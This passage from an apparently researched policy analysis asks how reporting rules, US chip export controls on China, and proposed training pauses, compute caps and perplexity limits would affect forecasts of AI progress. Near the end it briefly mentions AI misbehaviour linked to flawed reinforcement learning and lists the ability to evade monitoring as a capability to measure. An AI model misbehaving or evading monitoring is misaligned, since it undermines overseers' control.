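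In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay doesn't directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models, but a developer could reasonably take it as a sign that deadlines are negotiable.

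Expectations of stricter policy have probably risen over the past year, but it's hard to attribute the rise to the reporting rules. The attack on Hugging Face would have led to calls for regulation even if SB 53 had never passed. Most of the evidence of this rise also concerns audits and reporting, and stricter audits are a much smaller step than licensing.

There is also no clear evidence that developers have changed their investment or training plans because they expect licensing. AI progress has sped up since the rules began, which makes a large slowdown implausible but doesn't exclude a small one. Some of the acceleration could come from companies rushing because they fear a halt, though AI's help with research probably explains most of it.

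### How greenhouse gas reporting changed emissions

Research on pollution provides better evidence that reporting alone can change conduct. Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions. In 2012 it began publishing each facility's figures. The rule neither limited nor taxed emissions.

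In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023), Sorabh Tomar found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the figures became public. They seem to have used the data to compare themselves with their peers, and concern about future legislation appears to have motivated them. Measuring emissions without publishing them did not have this effect.

Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang also studied this programme and found that power plants covered by the rule cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent. But companies that also owned plants outside the programme shifted some emissions to those plants, so part of the improvement in the published figures came from moving emissions elsewhere.

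These findings are about emissions, so they apply to AI only by analogy. If reporting rules reduced training compute by 7.9 percent, developers would fall about 19 days behind the trend. That is much longer than the three-day delay from compliance costs, but if models typically differ from the trend by a factor of 2, it is still only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would barely affect the accuracy of a training compute forecast.

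The real effect on compute is probably smaller. An emissions report contains a number that regulators and the public want to see fall. SB 53's transparency reports describe risks and safeguards, and developers don't have to include the compute they used. The rules are more likely to change safety practices, for example if one company sees that a rival tests its models more thoroughly and decides to catch up. If Tomar's result carries over, published frameworks will influence safety practices more than the confidential summaries companies send to California.

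Forecasts of safety incidents are much more vulnerable. Suppose developers used to disclose one serious incident in five, and a new law makes them disclose four in five. The number of disclosed incidents then quadruples even if the models are no more dangerous. California is due to begin producing annual summaries of incident reports in January 2027, and New York a year later. A forecaster who appends those figures to older counts from news stories would mistake better reporting for a sudden rise in danger.

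## Export controls on AI chips

US export controls have restricted the supply of chips to Chinese developers since October 2022, whereas reporting rules don't affect chip supply. The controls are the closest thing so far to a lasting AI policy shock whose effects forecasters can look for in the data.

### Four years of changing rules

The first controls covered all chips above certain performance limits, and the US Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. A month later, Commerce began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

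US policy changed direction several times in 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a January rule that required licences for advanced chip sales around the world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce key parts of the rule. The administration also restricted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits, in April, then lifted the restriction in July. A September rule extended existing restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, but the government suspended it for a year in November, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

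President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule had officials review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, and it capped exports of each product to China at half the number shipped to US customers. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year.

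Export controls tightened again in November 2026. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that a new rule limits sales to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis's work, adds that the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

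### How companies adapted

Companies stocked up when they expected export rules to tighten. Gardizy and Liu reported in *Nvidia, Oracle Race to Get AI Chips Out of U.S* that Nvidia and cloud providers such as Oracle rushed to ship chips abroad ahead of a new export rule. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, stockpiled foreign components in 2024 and 2025. The firms in Lucas's example had a similar reason to buy machines before a tax credit ended. Shipments just before a deadline are therefore a poor predictor of shipments after it.

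Nvidia also designed chips that fell just below the limits. Epoch AI cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, and most were these designs. This is clear bunching below a threshold. The US government responded by moving the limit, as it did with the H20, and blocked a later design, the B30A, according to The Decoder.

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that Alibaba and ByteDance did so through cloud providers that operated legally.

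Other chips reached China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.) Its estimate for 2025 is three times the one for 2024, and it attributes part of the growth to the H20 restriction. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000. SemiAnalysis puts it higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, which is roughly a million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts.

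Estimates of China's total computing capacity depend on which of these channels they include. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips and puts China's share at about an eighth.

China is also making more of its own chips. Huawei's output rose from a reported 200,000 in 2024 to about 800,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. This trend is a poor guide to later years because about a third of the 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In that case, a parts shortage would break the trend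 even if nobody's expectations changed.

### Training compute and the capability gap

Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and US models begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can show how the models compared as the rules tightened but has no baseline from before the controls. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capability scores for some leading models. The compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

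| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

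Even Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run in the table, used less compute than GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier. The gap in capability is much smaller. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

A conditional forecast gives a rough idea of how well Chinese developers used their compute. If GPT-5 was the US frontier in August 2025, and training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, then the frontier in November would use about 24 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. That is about a year's growth in effective compute, so the Kimi model should have been about a year behind. But OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi's score only seven months earlier, so Moonshot, Kimi's developer, got about four times as much out of each operation as assumed in the forecast.

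That could be the shift towards efficiency that Lucas's argument predicts for developers short of chips. SemiAnalysis says that constraints led Chinese companies to find cheaper ways of running models. But the growth rates in the calculation are only illustrative, and compute alone is a poor predictor of these scores. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower.

Measurements from 2026 differ on whether the capability gap has narrowed. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had chosen in advance. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) counted the days between a public closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Chinese models have led the open-weight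 group for most of this period, so the open-weight lag is a reasonable proxy for the Chinese lag.

| Comparison | Date | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests DeepSeek chose | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Best open-weight models, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
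| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private software test, they scored 44 and 78. Chinese models lagged further in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's July model gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in about 20. The two-to-three-month lag at the end of 2026 therefore probably understates the gap, though the latest Kimi model has clearly kept China close to the public frontier.

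The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. By Epoch AI's measure, the best scores have risen almost twice as fast since 2024, so a seven-month lag now represents nearly twice as many points as before. Chinese developers must have sped up too, or the lag would have grown. A forecaster who expected the controls to halt their progress would have missed this.

### No comparison case

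None of these figures measures how far behind China would have been without the controls. Measuring that would require a comparable country with similar talent, money and government support that could buy any chip it wanted, and there isn't one. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored slightly below a DeepSeek model from March. This suggests that access to chips is not enough, but Mistral is a poor substitute for a China without controls.

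Chinese developers may also have caught up by training on the output of US models (distillation). Anthropic strengthened its defences against this in 2026, and a two-month lull in major Chinese releases followed. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) notes that many took the lull as proof that Chinese models depended on distillation, but argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out despite the defences, is a counterexample. One model isn't enough to settle whether they depended on it. If distillation did help, the small gap is due less to efficient training, and further defences would be more likely to widen it.

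The size of the shock is also uncertain. Smuggling and renting reduced it by an unknown amount, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. China's government also limited imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them again, and for several months it did not let companies order the H200, according to Tom's Hardware. A fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales therefore reflects both governments' policies.

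### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Those who think the controls worked point to the shortage of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Later figures from Epoch AI support the claim about Huawei. Its best chip has about half the performance of an H100, and it will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that trying to use Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

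Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that a long lockout would give rivals room to grow, as TeckNexus reported. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, but Chinese chipmakers have grown. They delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026) cites a Financial Times forecast that Huawei's AI chip sales would rise by at least 60 percent in 2026.

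Both sides can be right, because Huawei can win a large share of the market while chips are still scarce. The evidence for a shortage is stronger than the evidence that substitution will end it. US controls also cover the machines that make chips, which keeps Huawei's manufacturers from matching Nvidia's. A ban on chip sales alone might have helped Chinese chipmakers much more. IFP argues that China's government is likely to create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sells. If so, the controls explain only part of the substitution.

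### Was this a modest intervention?

The controls were a modest intervention for the purpose of forecasting global computing capacity. Even if China's share of about 10 percent disappeared, capacity would fall only about a month behind its trend.

For a forecast about China, the October 2022 export controls were a regime change rather than a modest intervention. The best chips had been freely available and now required a licence, and that requirement has survived a change of president. The later rules look more like Leeper and Zha's small persistent shocks, since each closed a gap that companies had used to get around the previous one. A developer who saw the limits extended to redesigned chips, and then to Chinese-owned companies abroad, had good reason to expect an eventual rule on rented chips.

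The reversals of 2025 and 2026 make it harder to say what companies came to believe. In Leeper and Zha's model, people soon forgot four large shocks once money growth fell back. If Chinese buyers had reasoned that way, they would have returned to Nvidia as soon as the US government relented. They may instead have learned, like Lucas's household with randomly varying income supplements, that a licence this year is little guide to supply next year. That would explain why substitution continued when the rules loosened, but so would the Chinese government's import limits.

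The November 2026 rule is too recent to have affected any of the measurements above. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the rule came amid divisions within the administration and in the week of a planned visit by Trump to China. Companies could reasonably doubt that it will last, but they have already responded. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and suggests that Chinese developers may move training to China while running finished models abroad. A forecast for 2027 based on data from the past four years assumes that Chinese developers can keep renting restricted chips overseas.

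## Training pauses, compute caps and bans

US export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy. Several newer proposals would restrict every frontier developer, including the American companies that set the global trend. These proposals all look like regime changes, but they may not all make trend-based forecasts useless. In Leeper and Zha's simulations, large, brief shocks did less lasting harm to a forecast than small, persistent ones, so the most dramatic AI policy may not be the hardest to forecast.

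### Five kinds of limit

Developers can pause voluntarily. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers did. Some have since paused on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its top models for a time in September 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

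In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would impose a compulsory pause on advanced AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules for reviewing models, so it has no fixed end date. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its level of support unclear.

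A lasting compute cap limits how much computing power developers may use for training or research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and much of the rest goes to serving customers. Companies would publish a breakdown of how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

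A moving capability limit applies to the models themselves and rises over time. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

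A ban has no planned end. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI, including any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also direct the US government to seek international agreements that do the same, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

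The table applies the four questions to each AI policy. The figures for training compute assume that it would grow 5-fold a year without the policy.

| Policy | Size compared with past variation | Duration | Precedent in AI | Effect on what developers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delay of six weeks | Small: 17 percent less training compute | One-off | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic | Small |
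| Statutory pause | 55 percent less training compute after six months, 80 percent after a year | Until a regulator is ready | None | Large, because licensing may follow |
| Cap on research compute | 70 percent less for capabilities research in the example | Permanent | None | Large |
| Moving capability limit | None until a model reaches it | As long as developers keep to it | None | Unclear, because nobody knows how fast the limits will rise |
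| Ban on superintelligence | None until a model reaches it, then very large | Permanent | None | Very large, because it removes a main reason to invest |

The voluntary delay is clearly modest. Even the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for would set METR's time horizon back by only 1.4 doublings at the rate since 2023, or about 1.6 standard deviations of the usual scatter. For the other policies, how long the effect lasts and what developers think will come next are much better guides to whether the policy is modest than the size of the effect.

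### Brief pauses and mild permanent rules

Suppose a government halts the growth of training compute for six months, and everyone treats the halt as a one-off. Compute then grows 5-fold a year as before, so it stays 55 percent below its old path. A forecaster only has to move the trend line half a year to the right.

A permanent rule that slowed growth from 5-fold to 4-fold a year would leave compute only 20 percent below its old path after one year, which is hard to see among the usual differences between models. But after about three and a half years the rule would have reduced compute by more than the halt, and after five years compute would be 67 percent below its old path.

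METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes a similar comparison between slower growth and a lower starting level. If the length of tasks AI can complete took twice as long to double, AI that can do month-long tasks would arrive 4.8 years later. If every model could complete tasks only half as long, but growth continued at the same rate, the delay would be 0.6 years. A lasting cap resembles the first case and a brief pause the second.

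Anthropic has adopted a mild, permanent rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. If a generation of models takes 90 days and the wait adds 14 days to each, progress slows by about 13 percent, and after five years the company is eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. This delay is longer than the 2023 letter asked for, but it is an upper limit because staff and older models can keep working during the wait.

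A permanent rule can also change behaviour before it has any direct effect. If a law capped training runs at 10²⁸ operations, 20 times the size of Grok 4's, the largest runs wouldn't reach the cap for almost two years on the current trend. Until then, a forecaster looking only at training compute would see no effect. But developers would know the cap was coming and could already be shifting their research towards efficiency.

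These examples support Leeper and Zha's result for long-run forecasts. In the short run, a pause is much worse for forecasts because they fail as soon as the pause begins. The comparison also depends on people believing that the pause is a one-off. No government has yet halted AI training, so the first halt would show investors that it can happen, and they might demand a higher return on data centres for years afterwards.

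### Rushing, stockpiling and the overhang

Leeper and Zha's shocks are surprises, but a bill can take months to pass. Developers who expect a pause have a reason to start their largest runs early, which would push training compute above its trend just before the pause. Firms in Lucas's tax credit example likewise bought machines while they were cheap, and chip buyers stocked up before export rules tightened.

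Developers can also keep buying chips and testing ideas during a pause, then train a much better model as soon as it ends. This stock of unused chips and ideas is called an overhang. The strongest version of the overhang argument is that a pause makes AI more dangerous, because progress then arrives in a sudden burst.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover warn that if a limit does not restrict algorithmic research, companies will accumulate discoveries they cannot yet use. Rivals might steal these discoveries, or a company that breaks the limit might use them to return very quickly to near the old trend.

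Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to estimate the size of the rebound. The model covers a period of 18 months in which AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Compute doubles every six months, and four times as much research compute doubles the speed of research. If a lab pauses for d months at the start, a milestone that it would have reached in month t arrives in month t′, where

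2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(d/12) − 1

A 12-month pause delays the earliest milestones by a year. The lab has four times as much compute when it resumes, so the last milestone, due in month 18, arrives in month 23, only five months late.

A forecaster who moved the whole trend line a year to the right would therefore be wrong by seven months at the end, even if nobody's beliefs had changed. This simple correction for a brief pause works only if the pause also stops chips from accumulating. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), could do that by blocking construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. If compute did not grow during Gan's pause, the last milestone would be 12 months late.

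The overhang argument has several good replies. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst outweighs the time gained. Governments might also keep the limit permanently, lift it gradually, or restrict algorithmic research too. In Gan's model, a lab that has paused for a year can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A regulator could therefore prevent a burst by restricting the lab's research compute after the pause.

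Gan also finds that a rebound can make a pause safer. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, where safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points. The lab spends an extra year with its weakest model but less time with each of the more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. This result assumes that doubling the speed at most doubles the danger per month, which people who worry about overhangs doubt.

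The overhang argument gives good reason to think that a pause may delay AI by less than the pause's length. But it is a much weaker argument against pausing, because even Gan's lab, whose stock of chips grows quickly, never fully makes up the lost time.

### How much would slower compute growth delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how METR's time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

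Y = F(A × C)

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and a larger λ means that experiments help more. After growth settles down, the model implies that

growth of Y = γ × [growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E]

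Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

They combined this result with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at half of month-long tasks then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the required success rate is 80 percent, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because developers must do more of the work after growth has slowed.

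These dates are outdated because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, whereas the doubling time in METR's November 2026 update was about 3.6 months. The model also assumes that experimental compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it leaves out AI's growing contribution to research. Cotra thinks this contribution explains most of the recent acceleration.

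The proportional relationship could still be useful. The table starts from the November doubling time and shows how long models would take to progress from week-long to month-long tasks, which is about two doublings. The last row uses the earlier example in which compute and efficiency contribute equally to progress.

| If compute growth halves | Fall in the time horizon's growth rate | Time from week-long to month-long tasks |
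|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, for comparison | None | 7 months |
| Efficiency depends only on compute | 50 percent | 14 months |
| Efficiency also depends on the number of researchers | About 45 percent | 13 months |
| Efficiency keeps growing at its old rate | 25 percent | 10 months |

Human researchers make little difference because Whitfill and colleagues assume that their number grows only 1.6-fold a year. The number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster. In its 2025 paper, METR also expected developers to offset part of a compute slowdown by investing more in algorithms, which would bring the result closer to the last row or even below it.

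The model has some empirical support. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over a range of about 10,000-fold, flattening a little at the highest levels of compute. If the flattening is real, a slowdown causes much longer delays. AI that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two, though models have already reached that milestone.

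### Which of these numbers would survive a pause?

All of these estimates come from years in which developers expected to keep getting more compute. Some describe technology, and others describe choices that a pause would change.

| Quantity | Estimate | Would it survive a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training compute on the time horizon, with unchanged algorithms (γ) | 0.45 | Probably, because it is mostly a technical relationship |
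| Return to experiments (λ/β) | 0.95 | Doubtful, because researchers would choose different experiments |
| Training runs' share of research compute | One-tenth | No, because developers can change it at once |
| Growth of total compute | 5-fold a year in the examples | Only if investors expect the pause to end |

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, but a rule might limit only large training runs. If a cap stops training compute from growing while experiment compute grows as before, their equation implies that the time horizon grows at 0.95/1.95, or 49 percent, of its old rate. A forecaster who simply assumed that everything moves in proportion to training compute would expect growth to stop.

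It is less clear how well experiments would work under a cap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible under a cap set at the number of computing operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or at eight H100 chips at once. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

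That claim may be too strong. The count leaves out failed experiments and later tests of whether an idea still works at scale, and the excluded half may have produced most of the gains. The compute used to develop new ideas has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. On the other hand, Barnett acknowledges that the data come from a time when compute was relatively abundant, and that researchers with less of it would use it more carefully. He expects strict caps to encourage innovations that need less compute, which is Lucas's argument applied to AI research.

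*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two possible effects of a compute cap. In an extreme version of Davidson's example, better algorithms would help only in larger training runs, so capability would eventually stop improving under a cap. But a long-lasting cap might also lead researchers to develop algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do. Past data cannot show how far they would succeed, because the leading companies have never had to try.

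Like a reporting threshold, a fixed cap becomes less effective as efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep that capability out of reach, a government with a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to lower it within a year to about 3 × 10²⁵ on the slow estimate, or 2 × 10²⁴ on the fast one. Developers who understood this would expect the cap to keep falling and would plan as if it were already much lower.

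### Would a perplexity limit still measure capability?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a measure for capability limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. The Rupture Brief reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76.

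A limit on loss relies on a reduced-form relationship, because it assumes that loss will keep predicting capability as it has in the past. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit covered only pretraining.

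Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) show that the relationship is already loose. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the time horizons are METR's.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 5 minutes |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Not in the data used here |

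Reinforcement learning helped raise the time horizon 24-fold between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining.

The limit could be easy to game. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives no probability to text containing that letter, so it would pass any test that bans low scores. An auditor would catch this trick, but might not be able to tell whether a new way of dividing text into fragments is an improvement or an evasion. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's view that developers could worsen the measured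 loss while barely reducing the model's real ability.

The prediction about reinforcement learning is the closest to Lucas's critique because it concerns how developers would respond to the limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 percent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. If that continued, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

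The 52 percent estimate comes from a period when developers could improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would have a reason to move chips and researchers into reinforcement learning, so progress could slow by less than half. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) points out that they might also use the wait to find better training methods. But the estimate could also be too high, because Larsen and colleagues consider it unclear how much further reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. They do think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

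Kaplan's evidence shows that developers can raise capability without lowering loss, but not how much more they would do so under a limit. They already had strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning. Still, gaming and a shift to reinforcement learning would both make models more capable than their loss suggests, so forecasts based on loss would probably be too low if they were wrong. The shift might also be dangerous, because Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents of AI misbehaviour.

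Kaplan would combine loss with measures of final capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A broader set of measures leaves fewer ways around a limit but does not eliminate them. Companies could also get around compute caps by relabeling their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that a definition of capabilities research has to hold up when companies try to avoid it. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

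### A pause that nobody expects to last

McCallum's dilemma about announced reforms that the public doubts also applies to a pause. If developers correctly expect a pause to end soon, the pause isn't a change of regime, and they will keep ordering chips for the rebound. If they are wrong, a forecast that assumes a rebound depends on their mistake.

As with the Reagan plans, people may be unsure which kind of pause they face. Suppose developers think there is an 80 percent chance that a pause is the short kind, which has a 1 in 6 chance of ending each month, and a 20 percent chance that it is the long kind, which has a 1 in 60 chance. If the pause continues, their beliefs change under Bayes' rule as follows.

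| Months since the pause began | Belief that it is the long kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 12 | 65% |
| 24 | 93% |

Developers can come to doubt that a pause will end on schedule even if the government announces nothing. Those who kept buying chips in the first few months would then start cancelling orders in the second half of the year. The overhang would stop growing, and a forecast of rapid recovery would become less reliable even though the law had not changed. The Sanders and Casar pause would be open to this doubt because it depends on how quickly a new agency can write its rules.

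Research on dangerous viruses provides a precedent. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It intended to resume funding once it had worked out a policy. The pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017.

The National Institutes of Health initially paused 21 gain-of-function projects but later made exceptions for 10 of them. When the pause ended, the government introduced a special review for proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and it allowed two well-known bird flu projects to resume under that review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research.

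A forecaster in 2014 who treated the pause as a single event would have been right that funding would resume, but wrong about how soon and under what rules. The 2014 pause provides little evidence about how quickly AI training would rebound, though, because it covered a small number of projects that depended on federal grants, and virologists' equipment did not double every few months while they waited. AI developers have private money and fast-growing computing capacity, so they could recover much faster if the rules after a training pause let them use that capacity.
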